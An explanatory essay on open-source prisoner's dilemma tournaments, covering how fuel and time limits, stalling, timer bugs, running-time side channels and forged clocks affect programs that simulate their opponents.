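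The 2011 interpreter always sent the word "exhausted" to the right program. In the 2014 tournament, a message meant for TrollBot went to the copy that TrollBot was simulating, which had run out of time and still returned a move.

SmarterMirrorBot would also have cooperated with more time, so its move didn't change. But the fault allowed other programs to make different moves depending on how much time they had. For example, a program could run a 6-millisecond simulation under a 10-millisecond limit, then defect if the simulation finishes and cooperate if it doesn't. In a real round, which allowed 5 seconds, the simulation finishes and the program defects. If a simulator gives a copy of this program 4 milliseconds, the simulator's timer goes off during the inner simulation, and the copy treats the signal as its own timeout and cooperates. Since the simulator's timer goes off only once, the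 copy can then run past its 4 milliseconds.

The reader who found the fault reported it to the organiser and suggested a possible solution. The usual solution is to label each timer's signal, so that a "time" command catches only the signal from its own timer and lets the others through. Haskell's standard timeout function does this. The reader warned that some race conditions would remain, meaning results could still depend on which of two events happened first. TrollBot and the copy of SmarterMirrorBot both used 10-millisecond timers and started them almost together, so a small delay in the computer's scheduling could determine which went off first.

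## What running out of fuel is taken to mean

The faulty "time" command was one of two mistakes behind TrollBot's strange success in 2014. According to a note above its code, TrollBot defects if its simulation runs out of time, but the code makes it cooperate. Another reader pointed this out in the comments on *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*. When TrollBot's author changed the code to defect, as intended, the good results disappeared.

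A simulator that gets back only "exhausted" or "Nothing" still has to make a move, so its author has to choose one for that case in advance. Running out of fuel then affects the game just as a move would. If an opponent's author can guess the default move, they can write a program that deliberately makes the simulation run out of fuel.

The organiser of a contest separately decides how to score a real player that runs out of fuel. A simulated copy may run out when the real player wouldn't.

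### When silence counts as cooperation

Suppose a mimic cooperates if its simulation runs out of fuel. This can make sense, since many programs are slow because they are simulating their opponents, and people who write such programs may well want to cooperate.

Someone then enters a program that idles for 9,950 steps and defects. The copy has only 9,900 units, as before, so it runs out of fuel while still idling. The mimic cooperates and gets 0. In the real game the program has 10,000 units, finishes idling with 50 left, defects and gets 7.

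This works even in a language that is monotone in fuel, where the copy could never answer "cooperate" if the real player answers "defect". The copy doesn't answer, so the mimic uses the "cooperate" that its author set as the default. Against a mimic with this default, an idle loop achieves what the critic wanted in 2011.

Readers of Yudkowsky's list of variants saw the possibility immediately. One imagined entrants adding a loop to the end of their code that did nothing until the 9,999th instruction, to break any program trying to simulate them. This reader wasn't sure the trick would be rational but was quite confident that some entrants would use it. Another planned a "cloaked tit-for-tat" for a match of many rounds. It would copy the opponent's previous move until the last three rounds and then defect, and its code would be so convoluted that every move took exactly 10,000 instructions.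 The padding would hide the final three defections.

The first of these readers suggested limiting the depth of nested simulations instead of the number of instructions. Idling uses no depth, so the loop would achieve nothing. But a program that loops forever uses no depth either, so the organiser would still need a limit on steps or time to stop it.

### Why equal budgets leave a gap

No simulator is efficient enough to follow every program to the end, so efficiency alone won't defeat stalling.

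Suppose each player has *B* units of fuel, and the simulator needs *c* of them for everything apart from running the copy, such as starting the simulation, reading the result and returning a move. The copy then gets at most *B* − *c* units, so any program that takes more than *B* − *c* steps but no more than *B* will finish in the real game and run out of fuel in the simulation. With 10,000 units and an overhead of 100, this happens to any program that takes from 9,901 to 10,000 steps. Even with an overhead of one unit, it happens to a program that takes exactly 10,000 steps. Doubling both budgets doesn't help, since the stalling program can idle for longer.

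A reader made essentially this argument in the comments on *Reformalizing PD*, a LessWrong post about programs that read or run each other. The reader gave every player a limit of *S* steps and imagined a program that takes exactly *S* steps to decide, and whose move nobody could learn without running it to the end. Cryptography might achieve this, but an idle loop is less secure, because a simulator that can read its opponent's code might delete the loop and run the rest.

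An equal limit protects a program from being simulated only if the program uses nearly all the steps it is allowed, whatever move it would play. A program that answers in 500 steps is as easy to simulate as ever. The reader's suggestion that the limit might weaken all simulation strategies, rather than just many of them, therefore goes too far.

The organiser could try to close the gap by making simulation use less fuel, but this would bring back the endless regress that fuel was meant to stop. If RUN used half a unit of the caller's fuel for every step of the inner run, a player could follow a 10,000-step opponent to the end with 5,000 units. But the reduction would compound with each nested simulation. Suppose two mimics each need 100 units to prepare. The real player uses 100 for its own preparation, 50 for the first copy's, 25 for the next copy's, and so on, which never adds up to more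 than 200. The fuel would never run out, so the chain of copies would never end.

### When silence counts as defection

The obvious defence is to treat an opponent that doesn't answer in time as a defector. The idling program from the earlier example then gets 2 instead of 7. The first reply to the *S*-step program in *Reformalizing PD* was that the simulator defects, because the other player's intention is obvious. According to a comment on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, a report on the 2013 tournament, several entries ran a timer alongside the simulation and defected against any opponent that took too long.

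Someone then asked what would happen if the slow program had a clever algorithm that happened to need *S* steps. The reply was that a program can't be clever if other programs can't distinguish it from one that always defects.

Blaming the author when a program runs out of fuel is reasonable if the author could have written a faster one, but less reasonable if the opponent is another simulator. A mimic answers an unconditional cooperator almost at once. It becomes slow only against a program that also simulates its opponent, even though neither author added unnecessary computation.

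Nor can the two authors solve this by writing better code. Suppose program A always runs B to the end before it moves, and B always runs A to the end. A's run contains a complete run of B and at least one further step, so A takes more steps than B. By the same reasoning, B takes more steps than A. Both can't be true, so at least one of the simulations has to end in silence. (The argument assumes that neither program makes random choices, and a small chance of cooperating without simulating is one way out.)

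If both mimics defect when their simulations run out of fuel before returning a move, they get 2 each, although each would have cooperated if its simulation had returned a cooperative move.

### Forty-four levels down

A reserve doesn't change this, but it changes the level at which the default move is used. Suppose a mimic starts with 10,000 units of fuel, passes 90% to its copy of the opponent and keeps 10% for everything else. The copy does the same with its 9,000 units, and so on. A mimic's work apart from simulating takes 10 units in total, so a copy with fewer than 100 units has too small a reserve to return a move.

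| Simulation | Fuel at the start | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9,000 | 900 |
| 10th | 3,487 | 349 |
| 20th | 1,216 | 122 |
| 30th | 424 | 42 |
| 43rd | 107.8 | 10.8 |
| 44th | 97.0 | 9.7 |

The 44th simulation is the first to start with less than 100 units of fuel. It runs out, and the 43rd has just enough in reserve to detect this and play its default move. The 42nd matches that move, then the 41st does, and so on up to the real player. If the default is to cooperate, both real players cooperate and get 4 each. Changing only the default to defect makes them both defect and get 2 each.

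The outcome is stranger if A and B have different defaults. Suppose A cooperates when a simulation returns no answer, and B defects. In A's real run, the odd-numbered simulations are copies of B and the even-numbered ones are copies of A. The 43rd is a copy of B, so it defects by default, and A ends up defecting. In B's real run, the 43rd is a copy of A, and B ends up cooperating. A therefore gets 7 and B gets 0, even though A's default is to cooperate and B's is to defect.

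If both players have 11,000 units instead, the 44th simulation starts with about 107 units and can still answer. Each player's move now comes from a copy of itself, so A cooperates, B defects and their payoffs swap. To choose the best default against a known opponent, an author would have to know the budget, the reserve and the overhead accurately enough to tell whether the last working copy was at an odd or an even level.

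A program can pass on a percentage of its fuel only if it can read how much it has left or the machine makes the split automatically, as Ethereum does with its sixty-fourths. A program in the 2011 interpreter can only pass on a fixed amount. If a mimic gives its copy 9,000 units, the copy also tries to give 9,000 to the next one. The copy has less than that left, so it runs out before the inner run uses up its allowance. The whole chain of simulations stops without an answer, and the real player gets the result "exhausted" with most of its last 1,000 units left.

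The default then applies only at the top level, where the opponent's simulation never reveals it, so a cooperative default is hard to justify. If A's author changes its default from "cooperate" to "defect", B's simulation of A still ends without an answer, so B acts as before and A gets more points. With percentages and a budget of 10,000, however, the same change against a trusting opponent would cut A's payoff from 4 to 0.

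### Scoring a player that runs out

Contest organisers have used several rules for real players that run out of fuel, and readers have proposed others. The table applies four of these rules to the payoffs used so far. The first number in each pair is the payoff for the program that ran out.

| Rule | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The 2013 "Other" result | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
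| Automatic defection | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Minus one for both | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Yudkowsky's list used zero for both. Under this rule a stalling program takes a risk, because an opponent that simulates it without a limit will run out of fuel in the real game and both will get nothing. A reader discussing a contest with the same rule said that a slow program acts as a defector against programs that simulate it, punishing them but losing points itself.

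Another reader complained that a separate penalty made the table of payoffs bigger for no reason, and proposed counting exhaustion as defection. This brings the game back to two moves and makes a suspicious simulator right more often. If a copy runs out after 9,900 units, the real player will probably run out too and count as a defector. The exception is a program that finishes in its last 100 units, which could make either move.

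Automatic defection makes stalling easier, though, because a program can loop forever and still receive 7 or 2, as if it had returned a defection. Under the other rules, a program that stalls before defecting has to stop idling in time to return its move.

The 2013 tournament's organiser tried to remove the incentives altogether. The rules, in *Prisoner's dilemma with visible source code*, had a third result called "Other" for any program that did not return one of the two allowed symbols, including programs that never finished, crashed or returned the word "Cooperate" as text. A program with this result got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for playing against a defector.

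The organiser explained that failing to finish is therefore always worse than defecting. In the table, it earns 4 instead of 7 against a cooperator and 0 instead of 2 against a defector. Tricking an opponent into not finishing should be pointless, since the trickster gets only what it would get if the opponent defected.

A reader noticed that a defector gets the same payoff whether its opponent defects or runs out of fuel, but the opponent gets less if it runs out. In a tournament where the highest total wins, a defector can therefore gain by making a rival run out. The organiser expected the effect to be small if there were many entries, and thought that a program reading its opponent's code closely enough to fall for such a trick would probably be looking for a way to cooperate. Someone replied that the effect could add up if every skilled entrant used these tricks whenever mutual defection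 was the only alternative.

After the tournament, a reader suggested giving both players −1 when a program fails to finish, so that nobody would gain by causing the failure. This would work, but everyone matched against a badly written entry would also lose points.

In 2014 the organiser reduced the penalty for not answering. According to a comment on that year's announcement, running out of time counted as defecting. Another commenter suggested a player that waits until the last possible millisecond to answer, so that opponents couldn't learn what it would do. Because secrecy isn't always useful, the same commenter also suggested a plain tit for tat that does no simulation, which other players could run to work out that they should cooperate.

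### Stalling in a real tournament

One entrant in 2013, Quinn, wrote a stalling program. It cooperated with the three entries that always cooperated. Against the others, it slept for 9 seconds and then defected. A simulator that ran it twice would need 18 seconds, which is over its 10-second limit.

Quinn assumed that anyone who ran the program twice would find out that it defected, and would defect in return. In that tournament, mutual defection gave each player 1 point. If a defector's opponent ran out of fuel, the defector still got 1 point, but the opponent got 0. Stalling would therefore leave Quinn's score unchanged and lower a rival's by 1 point.

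Quinn had heard that entrants might delete delays from an opponent's code before running it, so the program also included a timing check to fool them. No entry actually deleted delays.

Quinn's program scored 33, six points behind the winner. But many entries made random choices, and when a reader reran the tournament 100 times, Quinn's had the highest average, 37.08. This is weaker evidence for stalling than it seems, because the program in second place averaged 36.15 and had defected against everyone in the original tournament without any delay. Stalling mostly lowers other players' scores, so Quinn's high average probably came from defecting in a field that was easy to exploit. The delay may have lost Quinn points. One opponent that ran out of time against Quinn's program had cooperated with the program in second place, and Quinn noted that the original assumption might have been wrong.

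Someone who hadn't entered described a more extreme version called Hawkbot, which would stall for 9.999 seconds before defecting. Its inventor expected it to do extremely well against anything that tried to run it. Others replied that only a very careless program would run an opponent without a timer, and that Hawkbot could get at most 1 point from an opponent that failed to play. The inventor then admitted misreading the payoffs. Hawkbot would also have had just a millisecond to spare, so a small scheduling delay on the computer could have made it run out of time itself.

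An entrant in another contest, described in *The Darwin Game*, mostly avoided simulation because a slow opponent could make dozens of simulations per turn take too long, and because an opponent's code might contain something designed to disqualify any program that ran it. The entrant simulated only opponents with two or fewer opening parentheses in their code. This kept the simulations short but left the entrant without predictions for any opponent complicated enough to be dangerous.

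### Fallbacks and provisional moves

A program can prepare for running out of fuel by stopping early. One reader suggested dropping the analysis after 9,500 of 10,000 units and using the rest on a simple strategy. But the same reader noted that if players are known to give up at some point, their opponents have a reason to take slightly longer than that, hoping to face the simple strategy instead of the careful one.

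A larger reserve makes a simulator easier to outlast. If the simulator keeps back 100 units, a program must take at least 9,901 steps to outlast it. If it gives up at 9,500, then 9,501 steps are enough, and the program's author has almost 500 units of leeway. The reader thought that choosing how long to take was itself like a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who both answer quickly can predict each other, but each may gain by taking slightly too long for the other to simulate.

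Another reader wanted programs to be able to set their output at any time while running. A program could set its output to "cooperate", start a long simulation, and change the move if the simulation produced a useful result. If the fuel ran out first, the original move would stand. A commenter on the 2014 tournament similarly suggested that a simulation that ran out of time should return the player's current choice instead of "Nothing".

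This rule is the most forgiving one for an honest program, but it is also exactly what the critic needed in 2011. Suppose a program posts "cooperate", idles for 9,950 steps and then posts "defect". A simulated copy with 9,900 units of fuel stops while its posted move is still "cooperate", but the real player goes on to post "defect". If the simulator received the result "exhausted" instead, its author could choose a suspicious default, whereas this rule lets the stalling program's author choose the default.

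The organiser can keep most of the benefit by using posted moves only to score real players, and still reporting "exhausted" when a simulated copy runs out of fuel. Alternatively, a simulation could return the posted move with a warning that the copy hadn't finished, and the simulator's author could decide how far to trust it.

### BudgetBot

Most of the programs discussed so far give no answer because their programmers want to deceive someone or because two simulators are run against each other. An August 2026 post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, describes a program that misleads its opponent even though neither is true.

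The post was an attempt to avoid nested simulation by checking whether an opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't try to exploit a player it believes will cooperate. The checking program, NiceProbeInspector, finds the places in its opponent's code where the opponent runs the other player to see how that player will treat it, and replaces each with the answer "cooperate". If the edited opponent can no longer defect, NiceProbeInspector cooperates.

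BudgetBot simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the opponent's move, or defects if time runs out. The edited version has nothing to wait for, so it never times out and always cooperates. NiceProbeInspector therefore correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates.

In the real game, BudgetBot has to run NiceProbeInspector, including all its analysis. If this takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects against a program that is cooperating with it. BudgetBot is written to cooperate with such programs, but it failed to recognise this one. With the payoffs used here, BudgetBot gets 7 and NiceProbeInspector gets 0, the same result as if BudgetBot had been written to exploit it.

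The post adds that this problem extends beyond inspecting code, since any program that has to reach a conclusion within a limit may fail to do so. BudgetBot can also time out against a program that simulates its opponent and occasionally cooperates at random.

Changing BudgetBot's default to "cooperate" would fix this match, but any program that idles for more than a second could then exploit it. If the default stays the same, an author could shorten the limit from one second to one microsecond, and the edited program would still always cooperate. NiceProbeInspector would then certify a program that defects against practically everyone. To avoid this, it would have to compare BudgetBot's limit with the time its own analysis takes.

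A reply to the post proposed adding "gas", or fuel, to the game. Players would start with an allotment at the top level and give part of it to any program they simulated, which could pass some on to its own simulations. This is close to how the 2011 interpreter worked. Gas would turn BudgetBot's one-second limit into a definite number of steps, making it much easier to compare with NiceProbeInspector's running time. But each program could still pass on only part of its gas, and BudgetBot would still defect when that part ran out.

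## What running time tells the simulator

When a simulation finishes, the simulator gets the opponent's move and may also learn how many steps the opponent took to choose it. A program that cooperates after 20 steps can't have done much analysis, while one that takes 6,000 steps has probably done some. The simulator can often see exactly how much fuel the opponent used, even though the opponent can find it very hard to learn how much it has.

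### Who sees the bill

Security researchers call a leak like this a side channel. Information escapes unintentionally through a by-product of the computation, such as its duration. A covert channel is a route that someone deliberately uses to send information, although it was not designed for that purpose.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the term "covert channel". It considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to keep the data from the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program can encode the data in the bill for its work, or slow the machine down in a pattern that another program running at the same time can detect. Lampson calls a program confined if it can send information only to the program that called it.

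The builder of the 2011 interpreter also called its programs confined, arguing that deterministic programs can't detect how much of the machine's resources another program uses. This is true of real time. If a simulation keeps the computer busy for an extra second, a person with a stopwatch could notice, but the programs have no clock, and the delay doesn't affect their computations.

But the claim is wrong about the simulator, because the RUN command returns the leftover fuel to the program that called it. A caller that provides 5,000 units and gets 3,800 back can calculate that the copy used 1,200. In the builder's endless-loop example, the outer program also received the leftover fuel but ignored it.

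This doesn't break confinement in Lampson's sense, since a confined program may send information to its caller, but here the caller is also the opponent. Determinism makes the reading more useful to the simulator. The same program with the same input always takes the same number of steps, so one reading gives the exact count, with no noise to average out.

### How much a reading can reveal

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An opponent's move is either "cooperate" or "defect", so it carries at most one bit. A running time that is a whole number of units from 0 to 10,000 can take 10,001 values, so its exact value carries at most log₂ 10,001, or about 13.3 bits.

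The running time provides that much information only if the simulator initially assigns the same probability to every possible running time. If it instead assigns probability one half to a simple program that takes 20 steps and one half to an analytical program that takes 6,000, the running time provides one bit. That bit could still be useful, because the two programs might make the same move for very different reasons.

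A simulator can learn more by choosing the copy's opponent. Suppose it runs the copy first against a program that cooperates after 5 steps, then against one that idles for 1,000 more steps before cooperating. If the copy's running time is the same in both runs, it didn't run its opponent to the end. If the running time rises by 1,000 steps, it ran its opponent once, and if it rises by 2,000, it ran its opponent twice. The copy might cooperate in every case, so the simulator couldn't learn this from the copy's moves alone.

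Authors could also use running time as a covert channel. Two authors might agree that their programs will always take exactly 1,234 steps against an unconditional cooperator, idling if necessary. Each program could then run its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and check whether it takes 1,234 steps. Unlike Tennenholtz's text comparison, this would work even if the programs' texts were different. But the signal is easy to forge, since anyone who learns the number can write a program that takes 1,234 steps in the test and defects in the real game.

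To block such leaks, Lampson suggests letting the caller set the bill in advance, as a company does with a purchase order. In the interpreter, RUN could deduct the full allowance however much the copy used. The leftover fuel would then reveal nothing, but a simulator that allowed 5,000 units would use them all up on a program that cooperates after 20 steps. Lampson also mentions a less wasteful option, which is to limit how much information the channel can carry. If RUN rounded each deduction up to the next thousand, a reading would have ten possible values and carry at most 3.3 bits.

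### Finding the cost without a meter

Even if RUN hid the leftover fuel and returned only a move or the word "exhausted", the simulator could still find out how much fuel the opponent uses by running it repeatedly with different fuel limits.

In a language that is monotone in fuel, the opponent answers whenever its fuel allowance is at least some threshold *T* and runs out otherwise. The simulator can find *T* by bisection, starting with 5,000 units of fuel. If the opponent answers, *T* is at most 5,000, and the simulator tries 2,500 next. If the opponent runs out, *T* is above 5,000, and the simulator tries 7,500. Each run halves the range, so 14 runs are enough to find *T* among 10,000 possible values.

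Each run also uses fuel, either *T* units if it answers or its whole allowance if it runs out. The table shows the total fuel used for four opponents, ignoring the overhead of starting each run.

| Fuel the opponent needs (*T*) | Runs | Total fuel used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 1,274 |
| 500 | 13 | 6,263 |
| 1,200 | 14 | 15,805 |
| 6,000 | 14 | 82,527 |

With a budget of 10,000 units, the simulator can't finish measuring an opponent that needs 1,200 by bisection. No run uses more than *T* units, so the total is never more than 14*T*, and bisection is certain to fit within the budget only if *T* is at most 714. If RUN returned the leftover fuel, the simulator could measure the 1,200-unit opponent in a single run, using 1,200 units.

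A rough estimate takes much less computation. The simulator can start with an allowance of one unit and double it until the opponent answers. For the opponent that needs 1,200 units, this takes 3,247 units in total and shows that *T* is between 1,025 and 2,048. In general, doubling finds *T* to within a factor of two using fewer than 3*T* units.

A simulator can find out whether its opponent takes more than 100 steps by running it once with 100 units of fuel and checking whether it returns a move. The run uses at most 100 units plus overhead, and its one-bit result is enough to separate most programs that always make the same move from those that run their opponents.

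Hiding the leftover fuel also wouldn't stop a program that can read its opponent's code, because it could include its own interpreter and count the opponent's steps. Each step would then use more than one unit of fuel.

Bisection is less reliable when the budget is measured in seconds. If a scheduling delay makes the opponent miss a limit it would normally meet, the simulator goes on to search the wrong half of the range. Repeating each run would reduce this risk, but the method is already slow and this would make it slower.

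### Timing tests in 2014

Two entrants in the 2014 tournament used a single time limit to learn something about their opponents, because the "time" command didn't report how long a simulation took.

Each match had 100 rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation gave both players 3 points and mutual defection gave them 1 each. If only one player defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Eleven bots entered and all played each other. The lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one was left or the survivors tied. The organiser repeated the whole contest 1,000 times.

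The bot DavidMonRoBot (DMRB) used timing to check whether its opponent ran simulations. It ran a copy of the opponent against TimeoutBot, a bot that never finishes, under a time limit. If the copy answered in time, DMRB assumed that the copy hadn't tried to run TimeoutBot. It then simulated the next few rounds against the opponent and chose the moves that would score the most. If the copy didn't answer in time, DMRB assumed that it was stuck running TimeoutBot and played tit for tat.

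DMRB's test can misclassify a simulator as dumb. If the opponent sets a shorter time limit than DMRB's, it stops simulating TimeoutBot and answers before DMRB's limit expires.

The author also limited DMRB's simulations to a few hundred milliseconds of its 5 seconds per turn, so that opponents simulating it would be less likely to run out of time. This is the opposite of stalling, and it makes sense for a bot meant to show other players that it will cooperate.

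TwoFacedTit ran its opponent against MirrorBot, which simulates whoever it plays, with a limit of 10 milliseconds. If the opponent also simulated whoever it played, the two would simulate each other endlessly. TwoFacedTit's author therefore treated a timeout as a crude sign that the opponent was simulating TwoFacedTit. If the run timed out, the bot cooperated. Otherwise, it played tit for tat and defected in the last round.

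This test can't distinguish a simulated copy of TwoFacedTit from the real player, although the author described it as a test of whether TwoFacedTit was being simulated. Both run the same test on the same opponent and get the same result if they have enough time. TwoFacedTit therefore also cooperated with slow opponents in the real match. A bot that idled for 11 milliseconds and then defected in every round should have beaten it 500 to 0.

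CheeseBot and DMRB tied for first place overall, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot (VOFB) came third and TatForTit came fourth. The 1,000 repetitions had only three different results.

| Winner or winners | Repetitions |
|---|---|
| CheeseBot, DMRB and VOFB tied | 963 |
| TatForTit alone | 32 |
| CheeseBot and DMRB tied | 5 |

The organiser thought the three top bots did well because they worked similarly. Each simulated its opponent to find out whether a defection would be punished, and cooperated if so. Only DMRB's description includes a separate timing test to identify simulators. The three usually tied, so the standings don't show that the test helped.

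DMRB's author doubted that it had. Only three of the other ten bots were dumb in the author's sense. The author had expected more dumb bots from the example players, but those players did not take part. In hindsight, the author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

The test may even have lost DMRB points. SimpleTFTseerBot normally simulated its opponent, but in the last round it cooperated without simulating, so DMRB classified it as dumb and defected. On its first turn, SimpleTFTseerBot simulated the last round, found that DMRB would defect there, and defected immediately. Both bots defected for the whole match and got about 100 points each, when steady cooperation would have given them 300 each. By comparison, defecting in the last round against SimHatingTitForTat, a dumb bot, gained DMRB 2 points.

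SimpleTFTseerBot's author had asked the organiser to replace it with VOFB, but the organiser entered both in the tournament.

Repeating the contest 1,000 times did little to strengthen the evidence, because most of the bots were deterministic and the same matches had nearly the same results each time. Every repetition also used the same eleven bots, and a different group might have produced a different winner. Measuring how much the timing test helped DMRB would require running DMRB with and without the test against many groups of opponents.

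Two of the repetitions suggest a risk of measuring fuel by the clock. VOFB and TwoFacedTit normally cooperated, but VOFB defected in round 43 of one match and TwoFacedTit defected in round 50 of the other. Both times, the two bots then defected for the rest of the match. Nobody confirmed the cause, but commenters suspected unusual processing times, since TwoFacedTit made no random choices.

SimHatingTitForTat was meant to punish bots that used simulation to exploit it. It detected them only by their past moves, without using simulation or timing. It cooperated in the first round, then played tit for tat as long as its opponent had done the same. Once the opponent departed from tit for tat, it defected for the rest of the match.

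It survived the first stage in all 1,000 repetitions and, according to its author, had the second-highest average score after CheeseBot. An opponent can't hide its past moves by stalling, and reading them takes almost no time. But they don't reveal that a player will cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in the last, which is how DMRB gained its 2 points. A one-shot game has no past moves to read, but a simulator can still measure running time before its only move.

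### Distrusting slow cooperators

During the 2011 discussion, a reader suggested that people already use a timing test, distrusting anyone who is slow to agree to cooperate because that person may be working out whether to defect. Someone with a quick, simple rule for cooperating seems safer, and the reader saw passing this test as an advantage of tit for tat.

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives a game-theoretic explanation. In its model, player 1 receives an envelope in each round containing the amount she could gain by defecting. She can open it before she chooses or leave it closed. Player 2 sees whether she looked and what she did, then decides whether to end the relationship. If player 2 stays, another round follows with probability *w*.

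Player 1 gets *a* whenever she cooperates, so steady cooperation is worth *a*/(1 − *w*) in total. If she defects, she gets a small amount *c*ₗ with probability *p* or a large amount *c*ₕ with probability 1 − *p*. There is an equilibrium in which she cooperates without looking and player 2 leaves if she looks, provided that

*c*ₗ*p* + *c*ₕ(1 − *p*) ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*).

If player 2 doesn't mind her looking and leaves only when she defects, cooperation requires *c*ₕ ≤ *a*/(1 − *w*). This condition is stricter because steady cooperation has to be worth at least as much as the largest temptation, not just the average one.

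For example, if *a* is 1 and *w* is 0.8, steady cooperation is worth 5. Suppose defection is worth 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 20 in the other. If player 1 opens the envelope and finds 20, she'll defect, since cooperating is worth only 5. If she never looks, defecting is worth 3.8 on average, so she does better by cooperating. Suppose player 2 gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 10 when she defects. If she defects only when the temptation is large, he loses 0.1 per round on average, so he has good reason to leave as soon as she looks.

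Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. For each of 50 values of *a*, they started from 10,000 random mixtures of strategies and recorded the result after 1,000 generations. The populations settled into patterns that matched the model's equilibria, including cooperation without looking.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on people that partly support the model. In one, participants chose whether to see the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating cooperators more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating cooperators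 were in fact more trustworthy.

*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) reports a repeat of the cost-checking experiment with a planned sample of 1,306 pairs. Half of the people deciding whether to help knew that their partners would learn whether they had checked the cost. The partners then chose how much money to entrust to them. Again, people who helped without checking were more trustworthy, but the evidence that partners trusted them more was mixed. The result didn't extend to people who paid to punish someone else's bad behaviour.

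Another set of three experiments gave mixed results. In the first, observers expected people who looked at the payoffs to be more selfish, but those people weren't. In the other two, participants reported how much they look at payoffs in everyday life, and those who reported looking a lot were more selfish. A single look may therefore be a weaker sign of selfishness than a habit of looking.

The claim that people cooperate more when they decide quickly has a similar problem. In one well-known experiment, people under time pressure contributed 8.6 percentage points more to a common pool than people who had to wait. When several laboratories repeated the experiment, the difference was −0.37 points, but it rose to 10.37 points when they excluded everyone who had broken the time rules. This suggests that hurrying people doesn't make them cooperate, although people who decide quickly may be more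 cooperative to begin with. That association could be enough for an observer who only wants to predict behaviour.

The model of Hoffman and colleagues assumes that nobody can look while appearing not to. This is nearly true of programs, because a program can idle to seem slower but can't run a 1,000-step opponent in 20 steps. However, if its programmer has already studied the likely opponents, the program can find its opponent in a short list and return a prepared move almost immediately. A quick answer therefore shows that the program didn't run its opponent during the match, but its cooperation may still result from careful calculation beforehand.

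A slow answer is also harder to interpret in a program game. Player 1 opens the envelope to find out how much she could gain by defecting, but a mimic runs its opponent only to copy the opponent's move, so it can take thousands of steps without being designed to exploit anyone. The fastest cooperator is the one that cooperates unconditionally, and a simulator that can recognise it by its speed can safely defect against it.

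## Whether a simulator can hide the difference

A simulator controls everything its copy receives, including the responses to requests for the time or the remaining fuel, so it can falsify both. Doing so often takes little computation. But a program can also test its budget by using it up, and the simulator can't supply more fuel than it has. If a copy has 5,000 units of fuel and the simulator reports 10,000, the copy still stops after 5,000 steps.

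### A false fuel gauge

Suppose a language lets programs read their fuel meter, as Ethereum does, and a simulator passes 9,900 of its 10,000 units to a copy. If the meter showed the true amount, the copy could detect the shortfall in a few steps. The simulator can prevent this by adding 100 to every reading. After *n* steps, the copy reads 10,000 − *n*, the same as the real player at that point. The two runs go through identical states up to step 9,900, so if the copy has returned a move by then, the real player will return the same one.

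Giving the copy a false fuel gauge restores the guarantee that is lost when the copy can read its true fuel level. The copy may still run out, but it can no longer detect that it is short of fuel and cooperate for that reason.

Forging the readings also uses fuel. The simulator could run the copy in an interpreter that can return any reading, but if the interpreter uses ten units for each of the copy's steps, 9,900 units are enough for only 990 steps. The simulator would use less fuel by editing the copy's text so that every instruction that reads the meter adds 100 to the result. It would then have to find all of those instructions, including any in code that the copy assembles while it runs.

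An edited program might detect that its text has changed. Entrants in the 2013 tournament discussed this when the organiser considered giving each program its own source code as an input. One pointed out that a program could carry a cryptographic signature, a code that matches only the original text, and check the source it receives against that signature. Another replied that the simulator also supplies this input, so it can give the edited program the original text.

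A false fuel reading also makes it harder for honest programs to budget their fuel. Suppose a copy has 5,000 units but its gauge shows 10,000, and its rule is to pass 90% of its fuel to a simulation and keep the rest in reserve. It passes on 9,000. If the inner simulation is long, the copy runs out after 5,000 steps, before it can use its reserve, and the simulator receives the result "exhausted". With a true reading, the copy would have passed on 4,500, kept 500 and still been able to return a default move.

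### Clocks that run fast

If the budget is a length of time, the simulator can run the copy's clock fast, so that the copy finishes early.

This idea came up in the 2013 discussion of whether a program could use its position in the stack to tell who was running it. One reader said the stack check would fail if the opponent ran the program in a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer. The 10-second limit allowed about 10 billion instructions, which seemed more than enough. Someone objected that two such programs would run each other's virtual machines until both ran out of time. The reply was that a virtual machine could have its own time limit, and could speed up its clock to imitate a slower processor. The copy might then run as if it had 10 seconds when it had a tenth of a second.

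If a program searches for 9 seconds and returns its best answer, a simulated copy of it would search for 0.09 seconds and still return an answer. A simulator could repeat this shorter run nearly 100 times, which would help against opponents that make random choices.

However, the copy does only a hundredth of the computation. If the program needs a long search to determine that it should cooperate, the copy may return a different move even though its author never meant to deceive anyone.

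The copy can also detect the fast clock by counting how many instructions it runs per second on that clock. At 10 billion instructions in 10 seconds, a real player runs about a billion per second on its clock, and the copy runs about 10 million. Pretending to have a slower processor helps hide this, because an author who doesn't know the speed of the organiser's computer can't be sure what a low count means. But a slower processor explains a count that is half what the author expected much more easily than one that is a hundredth.

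### What virtual machines leave out

People who build virtual machines for practical use have run into the same limits. An influential 1974 definition describes a virtual machine as an efficient, isolated duplicate of the real machine. A program should have the same effect on both, except for differences caused by timing or by the resources available. The definition allows for timing differences because the software between the program and the hardware takes time to run, and because other virtual machines may be using the same hardware. It allows for resource differences so that an operator can give different virtual machines different amounts of memory.

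A simulated copy in a program game can use both exceptions. The definition also requires most instructions to run directly on the real processor, which excludes ordinary interpreters. A simulator has a similar choice between running its opponent directly, which is fast, and interpreting it step by step, which lets the simulator control what the copy reads.

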